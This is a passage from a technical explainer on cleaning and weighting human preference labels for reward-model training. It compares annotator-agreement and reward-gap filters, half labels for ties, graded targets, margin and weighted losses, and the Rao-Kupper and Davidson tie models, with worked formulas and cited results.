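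The difference between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence. It is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11 before accounting for the fact that the 75 repeated judgements came from only ten people. The researchers nevertheless used it to justify keeping only the "much better" pairs for their main tests, which reduced the judgements with a winner from 673 to 291. A few hundred repeats from more people would have been a much firmer basis for such a large cut.

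Repeat ratings are most useful when combined with agreement between annotators, because together they help separate the causes of a split vote. If two annotators disagree and each gives the same answer again, they probably have different tastes. If both switch instead, the outputs are probably near-equal, or the annotators weren't paying attention.

Few data sets contain exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues also compared the scores that the same person gave to prompts with the same meaning but different wording. They used PluriHarms, a data set in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. In 29% of the 281 comparisons, the two scores differed by more than 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

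An organiser could use such results to remove the least consistent annotators. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. It changed because the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by 13.2 points on average.

Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. The scale could also be partly responsible, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent by 15 points. If so, the filter would favour people who use one end of the scale. Either way, removing annotators changed the content of the labels as well as their noise, and the researchers leave open whether doing so would produce a better reward model.

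### Reward gaps from several models

When a data set has only one label per pair, a developer can't measure agreement between annotators. The developer can instead train several reward models, calculate the gap between the scores each one gives the chosen and rejected outputs, and check whether the output the annotator chose scores higher.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, applied this idea to a well-known set of human preferences that Anthropic had collected for training helpful and harmless assistants. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. With M models, and d_m for model m's score for the chosen output minus its score for the rejected one, the two measures for each pair are:

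mean gap = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_M) / M

spread = √( Σ (d_m − mean gap)² / M )

A high mean gap with a low spread across models suggests a reliable label. Suppose five models give gaps of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one pair and −1.0, −0.5, 1.0, 2.5 and 3.0 for another. Both means are 1.0, but the standard deviations are 0.14 and 1.58, and two of the second pair's gaps are negative, which contradicts its label. A mean near zero suggests a near-equal pair, and a clearly negative mean suggests a wrong label.

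In Anthropic's data, about 25% of pairs had a negative mean gap, even though the models had trained on those labels. For one of these pairs, the question was how to study for a test. The annotator had chosen the answer "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of useful advice, and the mean gap was −5.86.

To check the measure, the researchers had GPT-4 label pairs that the ten models hadn't trained on, and sorted these pairs by mean gap. GPT-4's label matched the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. This is decent evidence that the mean gap reflects real differences between pairs. It doesn't prove that the annotators were wrong in the lowest group, because GPT-4 and the reward models may share a bias, for example toward longer answers.

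Wang and colleagues also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing, those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate, and the rest were clearly more accurate. The worse-than-guessing result is partly circular, because the lowest-gap labels are the ones that contradict what the ten models learned from the other labels. A model trained on them will learn the opposite pattern and do badly on ordinary test pairs, whether the labels are mistakes or a consistent minority view.

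The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps was not the best training set either. The researchers suggest that these pairs may contain simple patterns that a model can learn without learning much about quality. A developer who keeps only the highest-confidence pairs could therefore end up with a model that handles little beyond the obvious cases.

Two precautions make the scores more trustworthy:

- **Score pairs that the model hasn't seen.** A model can memorise a wrong label and then appear to support it. Splitting the data into five parts by prompt, training on four and scoring the fifth, and repeating this until every part has a score, avoids the problem.
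- **Vary the models.** Ten copies that differ only in the order of the training data will mostly make the same mistakes, so a low spread between them is weak evidence. Models with different base models or training data are a better check.

A small reward gap does not reliably identify a disputed pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the size of the gap separates pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed from pairs on which they agreed. They measured this with AUROC, here the probability that a random disputed pair has a smaller gap than a random agreed pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. On these data, dropping the pairs with the smallest gaps would have removed disputed pairs no more often than agreed ones.

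### Does model-based filtering help?

The answer depends on where the errors are. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, studied this with simulated annotators, so that they could set the error rate exactly. They treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth and introduced errors in three ways:

- **Random flips.** Every label has the same chance of being wrong, however large the true gap is.
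- **Uncertain choice.** The better output wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/γ)), where a higher γ means more errors.
- **Noisy scores.** A random error changes each output's score before the comparison.

They found confidence filtering brings a significant benefit for some types of noise. A short calculation shows why the type matters. Under uncertain choice with γ = 1, the label is wrong 38% of the time at a gap of 0.5 and 5% of the time at a gap of 3, so dropping the closest pairs removes a large share of the errors. If labels are instead flipped at random 20% of the time, the error rate is the same at every gap, so dropping close pairs shrinks the data set without reducing the error rate.

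The benefit of filtering should also depend on how noisy the data are. Gao and colleagues trained language models directly on the simulated preferences, without a separate reward model, and measured how often their outputs beat those of the starting model. At error rates below 30%, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points, though training still helped at an error rate of 45%. So a filter that lowers the error rate from 45% to 35% may justify discarding a lot of data, while one that lowers it from 15% to 10% may not.

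Tests on real pairs are harder to interpret. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 125-million-parameter language model relabelled Anthropic's pairs, and the researchers trained a model about ten times as large on the pairs the small one was most confident about. They scored the results with a separate reward model, which they treated as the gold standard.

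| Training data | Harmless | Helpful | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 30% | 72.3 | 70.1 | 67.7 |
| Most confident 50% | 67.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| All pairs, small model's labels | 67.4 | 66.8 | 65.9 |
| Human labels | 66.2 | 66.4 | 64.4 |

Using less than a third of the data gave better results than using all of it, which is some evidence for filtering. But the confident pairs had the small model's labels instead of the annotators', so the test doesn't show whether filtering helps when a developer keeps the human labels. The final scores also came from a reward model, which would favour the small model's labels over human ones if the two models rank responses similarly.

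A more direct test of a filter is to ask people about the labels it keeps or changes. Models and annotators often disagree, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which side is wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several public data sets with an independent reward model and found a notable number of pairs in which the rejected answer scored higher, including in HelpSteer, where average ratings decided the winner. Such disagreements were rarer for code, where mistakes are easier to see.

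*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) includes such a test. Its filter keeps a label that the reward models support and reverses one that they contradict.

| Model used for filtering | People agree with kept labels | People agree with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 57% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 61% |
| Two reward models combined | 86% | 92% |

With the smallest model, people disagreed with 43% of the reversals, so reversing labels was only slightly better than chance. The combined filter did much better, but one of its two models was a "gold" model that the researchers treated as a reference, so the gain may come more from that model's quality than from using two models. For developers without such a model, removing a pair whose label the model contradicts is safer than reversing the label, because a wrong reversal adds a bad label as well as losing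 a good one.

### When disagreement isn't an error

Any filter based on agreement treats split votes as errors. If most disagreement reflects differences in taste, as Zhang and colleagues concluded, such a filter removes many labels that accurately record the raters' preferences.

Keeping only unanimous labels underrepresents minority preferences. Suppose that 70% of people prefer long answers, 30% prefer short ones, and nobody makes a mistake. By the same arithmetic as in the unanimity example, 93% of the unanimous labels favour the long answer and only 7% favour the short one. A reward model trained on these labels gets little training signal to favour brevity.

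Filtering also removes some topics more than others. Of the disputed MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined, 20% involved two different ways of refusing a request, and another 5% involved one answer that complied and one that refused. They later used a model to pick out the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a set of real user requests for testing chatbots. For 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse. A developer who drops disputed pairs could lose much of the data about refusals, where a reward model arguably needs the most guidance.

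The objection is strongest for pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite outputs, which made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. It is weaker where the preferences are mild, because the outputs may be nearly equal. Some filtering is hard to avoid if the reward model gives each output a single score, because one score per output can't represent opposite preferences, but there are ways to limit the harm.

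Filtering should produce a second file and leave the original, with every individual label, intact. The public release of HelpSteer2 contained about 10,000 pairs with combined labels and left out those with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues could study the disagreements only because the dataset's creators gave them the individual labels for all 12,000 pairs.

Individual labels also make it possible to train reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each output instead of one number, so that an output some people love and others dislike gets a wide distribution. One version trained by Zhang and colleagues chose the preferred output as accurately as a Bradley-Terry model (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref) and raised the AUROC for finding disputed pairs from 0.458 to 0.615. Another reached an AUROC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy. A detector with an AUROC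 in this range still misses many disputes and flags many pairs on which people agree.

**Filter by cause.** Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different kinds of unreliable answers need different treatment. Applied to the three causes of a near-zero average, and to unclear questions as a fourth, their advice leads to rules like these:

| Likely cause | Signs | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Mild labels on both sides, and people switch when they judge the pair again | Treat the pair as a tie or remove it |
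| Careless rating | One person contradicts the rest and their own earlier answer | Remove that label and keep the pair |
| Different tastes | Strong labels on both sides, and people repeat their answers | Keep all the labels |
| Unclear question | Annotators apply different meanings of "helpful", each consistently | Rewrite the question and collect new labels |

The last cause is the hardest to detect, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test, and so will one who always takes it to mean "supportive". Having raters explain their ratings, in writing or in short interviews, can reveal the difference.

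Sorting a whole data set by cause takes a lot of work, but a sample of 100 to 200 removed pairs is usually enough to show whether one cause dominates.

Developers who filter pairs should report at least the number of pairs dropped at each step, the agreement before filtering, and the removal rate for each type of prompt and each group of annotators. Comparing the style of the chosen responses before and after filtering is also useful. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a suitable method, which compares features such as length, formatting and emoji between chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response is longer in 55% of pairs before filtering and 65% afterwards, the filter has strengthened a preference for length.

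The most informative way to check a filter is to have people judge the pairs it removes. Chang and colleagues built pairs of conversations by instructing an AI agent to behave better in one than in the other, which gave each pair a label. They then used two AI judges in turn to discard pairs whose label looked wrong. The first judge discarded 36 of the 150 pairs that people also rated. The label matched the human majority in only 39% of those, compared with 84% of the pairs it kept, so the pairs it removed were mostly mislabeled. The second judge discarded ten more, but the label was correct in eight of them. If that held in a larger sample, the second judge would be discarding mostly good data.

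## Discarding near-equal pairs or keeping them with softer labels

Filtering removes pairs with doubtful labels, but annotators can also agree that two outputs are about equal, which makes the label reliable but leaves no winner. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner, so a developer can either discard such a pair or keep it with a training target between a win and a loss.

### Discarding close pairs

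Meta discarded near-equal pairs when it trained Llama 3, a family of language models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes four grades of preference: significantly better, better, slightly better and marginally better. Meta trained on pairs with the top two grades and dropped the rest because the two responses were too similar. It applied this rule to both the reward model and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without using a reward model's scores. The reward model was trained on pairs from all the preference data available at that point, while DPO used only the latest batches.

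Meta's rule would discard more than half of the tasks in HelpSteer2-Preference, where 44.8% had an average preference of "better" or "much better", 33.3% had a slight preference, and the rest averaged to zero. This is only a rough guide to the share discarded for Llama 3, since Meta's annotators chose from four grades instead of three.

Discarding near-equal pairs is simple, saves computing time and removes the labels most likely to be arbitrary. It makes most sense for a developer with plenty of data, such as Meta, which collected new preferences in each of six rounds of training. But close pairs often take annotators the longest to judge. Liu and colleagues, in their work on ordinal feedback, criticise Meta's rule for wasting that effort and for treating "better" and "significantly better" as the same label.

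Discarding near-equal pairs also removes evidence about which differences don't matter. If annotators rate a 300-word answer and a 100-word answer equally good, that is evidence that the extra length added nothing. Without such pairs, the model learns about length only from pairs where annotators preferred one answer, and they may have preferred the longer one because it was also more complete.

Dropping tie votes also exaggerates the preferences that remain. If 40% of annotators choose A, 20% choose B and 40% choose a tie, A has two thirds of the remaining votes, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.69. Splitting the tie votes equally instead gives A 60% of all votes, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41.

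Meta had another source of close comparisons. For some prompts, annotators improved the preferred response by editing it or asking the model to refine it, and Meta ranked the edited version above the original in the training data. The two versions may differ only slightly, but that ranking is probably more reliable than a "marginally better" vote between two unrelated responses, because the annotator was trying to improve the original.

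### Early use of half labels

Keeping ties is older than chatbots trained on human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games. People could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers gave each clip a target of 0.5 when people called the two equally good, and left out the pairs that people couldn't compare. The distinction is useful because "can't compare" may only mean that the clips show different things, rather than that they are equal in quality.

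They also ran experiments with a simulated judge, which preferred whichever clip earned more points in the game. In games where points are rare, both clips often earned nothing, so the judge reported a tie. Christiano and colleagues note that ties still give the reward model significant information, as long as they aren't too common.

*WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project, used the same target for text. It trained a language model to answer questions by searching the web, and people compared its answers. Its reward model was trained on about 16,000 comparisons, with ties treated as "soft 50% labels". More recently, SoliReward has treated pairs of passing videos the same way. These projects show that half labels are workable, but not that they work better than discarding such pairs.

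### The half-label loss

To use a half label, the developer writes the Bradley-Terry loss with a target y, the share of people who should prefer A:

loss = −y × ln P(A preferred to B) − (1 − y) × ln P(B preferred to A)

A win for A has y = 1 and a win for B has y = 0, and in both cases one term disappears and leaves the usual loss. With y = 0.5, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible winners:

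half-label loss = ½ × ln(1 + e^(−Δr)) + ½ × ln(1 + e^(Δr))

The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap is P(A preferred to B) − y, where y is the label. For a label of 0.5, the slope is zero when the model predicts 50%, positive when A's score is higher and negative when B's is higher. Training moves the gap against the slope, so it narrows the gap in both cases.

| Reward gap Δr | Predicted chance that A wins | Half-label loss | Pull back towards zero |
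|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.724 | 0.122 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.813 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.127 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 2.018 | 0.482 |

With a half label, a gap of 0.5 between the two rewards raises the loss only 0.03 above its minimum, so the model can still learn small differences that other pairs support. The gradient pulling the rewards together grows with the gap but never exceeds 0.5, while the gradient from a pair with a winner can reach almost 1 when the model strongly favors the loser.

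More training can't reduce the loss on a tie below 0.693, because the outcome is as unpredictable as a fair coin flip. If 40% of a data set consists of ties, they add at least 0.277 to the average loss. A rise in training loss after adding ties therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has become worse.

Half labels need almost no change to the software. Most machine-learning libraries have a cross-entropy function that accepts a target of 0.5. If the training code accepts only a chosen and a rejected output, the developer can enter the pair twice, once in each order, and give each copy half the usual weight.

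Christiano and colleagues also changed the loss to limit the damage from careless answers, a change that is easy to confuse with half labels. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so the predicted chance of a vote for A became 0.9 × P + 0.05. If the reward gap is 6 in favour of A and someone votes for B, the push towards B drops from about 1.00 to 0.04. At a gap of 0, it only drops from 0.50 to 0.45, so the adjustment has little effect on near-equal pairs where the rater had to pick a winner.

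### Half labels compared with coin flips

If annotators must choose between two equal outputs and do so at random, the target is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its average is 0.5, so the expected slope is the same as with a fixed label of 0.5. But the forced target has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the fixed label doesn't vary.

The noise matters when many near-equal pairs differ in the same way. Suppose that in 100 such pairs, one answer uses bullet points and the other doesn't. If a coin flip decides each winner, the share of wins for bullet points has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so a 55–45 split is not unusual. A reward model fitted to that split would learn to add 0.20 to the score of an answer with bullet points, while one fitted to the same pairs with labels of 0.5 would learn to add nothing.

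In the running example, one annotator preferred A and the other two gave both outputs the same score. Averaging their targets of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.67. If the other two had each been forced to choose and had tossed a coin, A's share of the three votes would also have averaged 0.67, but with a standard deviation of 0.24.

Half labels and forced votes have the same average only if the outputs are equal. If 60% of people would prefer A, a half label is wrong by 0.1 every time. A single forced vote is wrong by 0.4 or 0.6, but those errors cancel out over many similar pairs. The next table shows how many similar pairs, with one vote each, are needed for the average vote to match the half label's mean squared error.

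| True share preferring A | Error of a half label | Similar pairs needed for forced votes to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 99 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 24 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 3 |

Half labels are therefore a good choice only for pairs within a few points of an even split. If a developer sets a wide tie margin and gives every tie a half label, the model learns to treat real differences as ties. Discarding the ties does less harm in that case, because the model can still learn those differences from other pairs.

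### Graded targets

A developer can use more than three target values, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. "Slightly better" then becomes 0.75 or 0.25, depending on which response the rater preferred, and stronger preferences become 1 or 0. The loss formula stays the same, and training on a target of 0.75 moves the reward gap towards 1.10 instead of pushing it up without limit, as a target of 1 does.

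Liu and colleagues' assumption that labels are right on average applies here too. If 80% of people prefer A, the labels for that pair must average 0.8, which they could do in these ways:

| Allowed targets | Labels for the pair | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 from 80% of annotators, 0 from 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 from 60%, 0.5 from 40% | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 from 20%, 0.75 from 80% | 0.8 | 0.01 |

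Liu and colleagues prove that graded labels give a model no more room to fit noise than forced choices do. Their proof uses the fact that a weighted coin flip can turn any graded label into a forced choice. For example, a label of 0.75 becomes a win for A with probability 0.75. The flip adds noise but doesn't change the average label. They measure the room to fit noise with Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a class of models can match random signs.

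The variances in the table assume a favourable case, where annotators use only the two labels nearest the truth. If they ignored the middle options, a five-level scale would be no better than a two-level one. The result also depends on the average label being right. If 90% of people would agree with a typical "slightly better" label, a target of 0.75 trains the reward model towards a gap of 1.10, when the correct gap is 2.20.

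A developer can estimate the target for "slightly better" pairs by having new annotators judge a sample of them. The target is the share of new judgements that agree with the original winner. With 400 pairs and one new judgement each, the standard error is about 2 percentage points.

### Two experiments with graded targets

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on about 77,000 pairs of chatbot responses. They used a reward model with 27 billion parameters to estimate the preference probabilities, then drew labels at random so that their average matched those probabilities. The five-level labels took the values 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They trained two small models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, five times each on each kind of label. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on held-out pairs and on RewardBench.

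| Labels | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Exact probabilities | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

On held-out pairs, results for the different kinds of label differ by no more than ordinary variation between runs. On RewardBench, most of the gain came from adding the middle label, a tie option, which raised accuracy by about 3.5 points for Llama and 3.4 for Gemma. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma.

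However, the labels came from a model, and the researchers drew them so that the unbiasedness assumption held by construction. The experiment shows that graded targets help if the assumption holds, but it doesn't test whether it holds for human raters. The large model also ranked first on RewardBench at the time, so finer labels may have helped partly by transferring more information from that model.

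The gain also depends on the loss. With a hinge loss, which is zero once the chosen output's score leads by a fixed amount, three levels beat two by only 0.4 points on RewardBench for Llama, well within the variation between runs.

In the second experiment, the researchers kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties, giving each tie a target of 0.5.

| Share of ties | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
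|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2 | 76.6 | 93.6 | 83.2 |
| 25% | 93.4 | 76.7 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 82.8 |
| 75% | 92.7 | 77.5 | 95.2 | 82.4 |
| 100% | 34.3 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 49.3 |

Every mixture of ties and wins gave better held-out accuracy than wins alone. On RewardBench, some results improved and others got worse. A share of 25% was the only one that improved all four figures, but several of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs, so the results don't establish that 25% is best. Training on ties alone failed because a model can minimise the half-label loss by giving every output the same score.

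The design puts ties at a disadvantage they don't have in ordinary practice, because each tie replaced a pair with a winner. At 75% ties, the models trained on only 8,192 pairs with a winner, yet they ranked held-out pairs slightly better than models trained on four times as many. The choice is easier for a developer who already has the ties, because keeping them doesn't reduce the number of pairs with a winner.

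The models trained without ties also had average losses of 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma on the evaluation pairs, worse than the 0.693 they would have had by predicting 50% for every pair. They ranked more than 92% of held-out pairs correctly, so their reward gaps must have been far too large. Training with 25% to 75% ties lowered the losses to between 0.33 and 0.61.

The way the researchers drew the labels explains why. Under their three-level scheme, a pair on which 70% of people prefer A gets the target 1 in 40% of draws and 0.5 in the other 60%, which averages to 0.7. Without the ties, only the 1s remain, so the training data no longer show that anyone might prefer B, and the model can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the scores for A and B. The effect would be milder with human data, because some annotators do vote for B.

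Under this scheme, many of the "ties" weren't near-equal pairs, because even a 70–30 pair counted as a tie more often than not. The best share could be different with human tie labels.

### Preference strength inside or outside the loss

Graded targets change how large a gap the model should learn. Two other methods keep a full win as the target and use the strength of the preference, m, to change the loss. In HelpSteer2-Preference, m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

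required-gap loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(Δr − m))))

weighted loss = −m × ln(1 / (1 + e^(−Δr)))

Δr is the score of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one. Meta introduced the required-gap loss, usually called a margin loss, for Llama 2 in 2023. It subtracts m from Δr before calculating the loss, so the model must score the chosen output further above the rejected one to get the same loss. Wang and colleagues proposed the weighted loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. It has the same effect as showing the model a pair with m = 3 three times as often as a pair with m = 1.

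| Strength m | Required gap: push at Δr = 0 | Required gap: push at Δr = 3 | Weighted: push at Δr = 0 | Weighted: push at Δr = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 0.142 |

At a gap of 0, the weighted loss has a gradient three times as large for a "much better" pair as for a "slightly better" one. For the required-gap loss, the ratio is only 1.3. Its gradient for slight preferences is also larger than the plain loss's (0.731 against 0.500), although these labels may be close to guesses and should have less influence.

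The required-gap loss also distorts the learned probabilities. Suppose many annotators judge similar pairs, and 60% call A slightly better while 40% call B slightly better. The plain loss gives a gap of 0.41 and a predicted share of 60%, while the required-gap loss with m = 1 gives a gap of 0.73 and a predicted share of 68%. The weighted loss still gives 0.41, because both sides have the same weight. But if the votes for A were all "much better", they would count three times as much and the gap would rise to 1.50. The model's output would then mix how many people prefer A with how strongly they prefer it.

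Wang and colleagues compared the three losses on the same pairs, starting either from a general language model or from a reward model already trained on helpfulness scores. The table shows percentage accuracy on all of RewardBench and on its Chat-Hard category, which compares good responses with great ones.

| Loss | General start: overall | General start: Chat-Hard | Score-trained start: overall | Score-trained start: Chat-Hard |
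|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 80.3 | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Required gap | 91.5 | 78.5 | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.7 | 85.7 |

The weighted loss was best in all four columns, and its lead over the plain loss was larger on Chat-Hard than overall. Required gaps had little effect. These are small differences between single scores, so the consistent order is stronger evidence than any one score. HelpSteer3-Preference also used the weighted loss for its Bradley-Terry reward models.

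*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta removed the margin term, which required a gap between the two responses' scores, from the reward model's loss because its benefit shrank as the data grew. Dropping slight and marginal preferences may also have reduced the benefit, since it left only two grades of preference for the term to distinguish.

Neither method helps with a true tie. A tie has a strength of 0, so the weighted loss multiplies its term by 0, which amounts to discarding the pair. With m = 0, the required-gap loss is the plain loss, which still needs one response labeled as the winner. Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't test this case because their filter had removed pairs with an average strength of 0.

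The running example, a pair that leans slightly towards A, shows how the methods differ. Here m is the pair's mean score gap, 0.33. Positive numbers are pushes towards A, and negative numbers are pushes back towards B.

| Treatment | Push at Δr = 0 | Push at Δr = 2 | Gap at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 0 | 0 | – |
| Half label | 0 | −0.381 | 0 |
| Target of 0.67, the average of three votes | +0.167 | −0.214 | 0.69 |
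| Full win for A | +0.500 | +0.119 | Never |
| Full win, required gap of 0.33 | +0.583 | +0.159 | Never |
| Full win, weight of 0.33 | +0.167 | +0.040 | Never |

A weight of 0.33 and a target of 0.67 initially push the two outputs' scores apart with the same force, but only the softer target reduces the gap between them if it grows too large. This is the main reason to change the targets and not just the weights when a reward model gives near-equal outputs very different scores. A developer can also combine the two methods, using a softer target for slight preferences and a higher weight for pairs that several annotators judged.

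### Entering a tie twice with opposite labels

For the mixed ties in EditReward, Wu and colleagues use two opposite labels instead of a half label. If image A follows the instruction better and image B looks better, they enter the pair once as a win for A and once as a win for B. They argue that the apparent contradiction pushes the model to learn how the two qualities trade off.

The formula for the loss casts doubt on this. EditReward predicts a separate score for each dimension, but its ranking loss first combines them, in the final version by taking their average. Both copies of a pair therefore have the same predicted probability P that A wins. Their losses add up to:

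−ln P − ln(1 − P) = 2 × (−½ × ln P − ½ × ln(1 − P))

The expression in brackets is the half-label loss, so entering the pair twice is the same as entering it once with a half label and a weight of 2. For example, at a reward gap of 2 in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the two copies have losses of 0.127 and 2.127, which add up to 2.254, twice the half-label loss of 1.127.

The two copies also don't show which image was better on which dimension. If A had looked better and B had followed the instruction better, the developer would have entered the same two examples. To teach the model about each dimension, the developer would have to use the first copy to compare only the instruction-following scores and the second to compare only the visual-quality scores. The labels would then no longer contradict each other, and no dimension would need a half label.

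In practice, the two versions can differ slightly. If the copies land in different training batches, they push the model first one way and then the other, adding noise that a single half label avoids. EditReward also predicts how uncertain each score is, and greater uncertainty moves P towards 0.5. The model can therefore reduce the loss on a tie by predicting more uncertainty, without bringing the two scores closer. The same would be true of a half label in this model.

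The paper's ablation doesn't show whether duplication adds anything, because it compares a model trained on 130,000 pairs without the method to one trained on 200,000 pairs with it.

| Test | 130,000 pairs, no duplicated ties | 200,000 pairs, duplicated ties |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 62.24 | 63.97 |
| AURORA-Bench | 51.36 | 53.33 |
| ImagenHub | 32.45 | 36.18 |
| EditReward-Bench | 37.81 | 36.78 |

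The second model did better on three tests, but it had over 50% more data, which could explain the whole improvement. It did slightly worse on EditReward-Bench, the researchers' own test. That test is weighted towards groups of images with small differences in score, where better handling of ties should help most, but the drop is only about five of its 500 groups.

Wu and colleagues also report a smoother training loss and steadier gains in validation accuracy with duplicated ties. Half labels could produce the same pattern, and Liu and colleagues saw smoother training curves when they added ordinary ties with a target of 0.5. To separate the explanations, one could train three models on the same images and the same pairs with a winner. The first would leave out the mixed ties, the second would include each one twice, and the third would give each one a half label with a weight of 2. If the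 formula is right, the last two should perform about equally well.

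## Reward models that give ties their own probability

A model trained on half labels still predicts only two outcomes. It learns the same thing from ten votes for a tie as from five votes for A and five for B. A tie model instead gives "A wins", "B wins" and "tie" a probability each, and trains on the label the annotator gave. Two well-known versions extend the Bradley-Terry model, each based on a different explanation of why people call a tie.

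### Rao-Kupper: a threshold of perception

One way to derive the Bradley-Terry model is to assume that an annotator perceives the reward gap Δr plus a random error, and picks A whenever the perceived gap is above zero. If the error follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution, the probability of picking A is the logistic function of Δr.

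The statisticians Rao and Kupper changed one step of this in 1967. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, summarise their reasoning: some judges cannot perceive small differences, so a judge declares a tie when the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold α. A wins if the perceived gap is above α, and B wins if it is below −α. With θ = e^α as the tie parameter, this gives:

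P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−Δr))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^(Δr))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

When θ = 1, the threshold is zero, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. The three probabilities add up to one for any θ in the model. With u = e^(Δr), P(A wins) is u / (u + θ) and P(B wins) is 1 / (1 + θu). Over the common denominator (u + θ)(1 + θu), the numerators are u + θu² for A winning, u + θ for B winning and (θ² − 1)u for a tie. Their sum is θu² + (1 + θ²)u + θ, which equals the expanded denominator.

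This check is worth running in code, because it is easy to attach θ to the wrong output when copying the formula. If P(A wins) becomes e^(r_A) / (e^(r_B) + θe^(r_A)), then at θ = 5 output A can never win more than 20% of the time, however good it is. Testing with equal rewards doesn't reveal the error, since both versions give one sixth. When A's reward is 2 higher than B's, the three probabilities add up to 0.60 instead of 1.

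### Davidson: keeping the odds

The statistician Roger Davidson started from R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom in 1970. Applied here, the axiom requires the odds of A against B to depend only on their strengths, so that P(A wins) / P(B wins) = e^(Δr) whether or not annotators can choose a tie. The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule. At θ = 5 and Δr = 1, A wins 35.2% of the time and B wins 6.9%, so the odds are 5.1 instead of 2.7.

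Davidson added one more requirement, that the chance of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning chances, √(P(A wins) × P(B wins)). Together the two conditions give:

P(A wins) = e^(Δr/2) / D

P(B wins) = e^(−Δr/2) / D

P(tie) = 2ν / D

D = e^(Δr/2) + e^(−Δr/2) + 2ν

The parameter ν has the same role as θ, and setting ν = 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model. The probabilities add up to one because D is the sum of the three numerators.

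The table compares the two models' probabilities in per cent, with θ = 5 and ν = 2 so that both give equal outputs a two-thirds chance of a tie.

| Reward gap Δr | Rao-Kupper: A / tie / B | Davidson: A / tie / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 / 67 / 17 | 17 / 67 / 17 |
| 1 | 35 / 58 / 7 | 26 / 64 / 10 |
| 1.61 | 50 / 46 / 4 | 33 / 60 / 7 |
| 3 | 80 / 19 / 1 | 51 / 46 / 3 |
| 4 | 92 / 8 / 0.4 | 64 / 35 / 1 |

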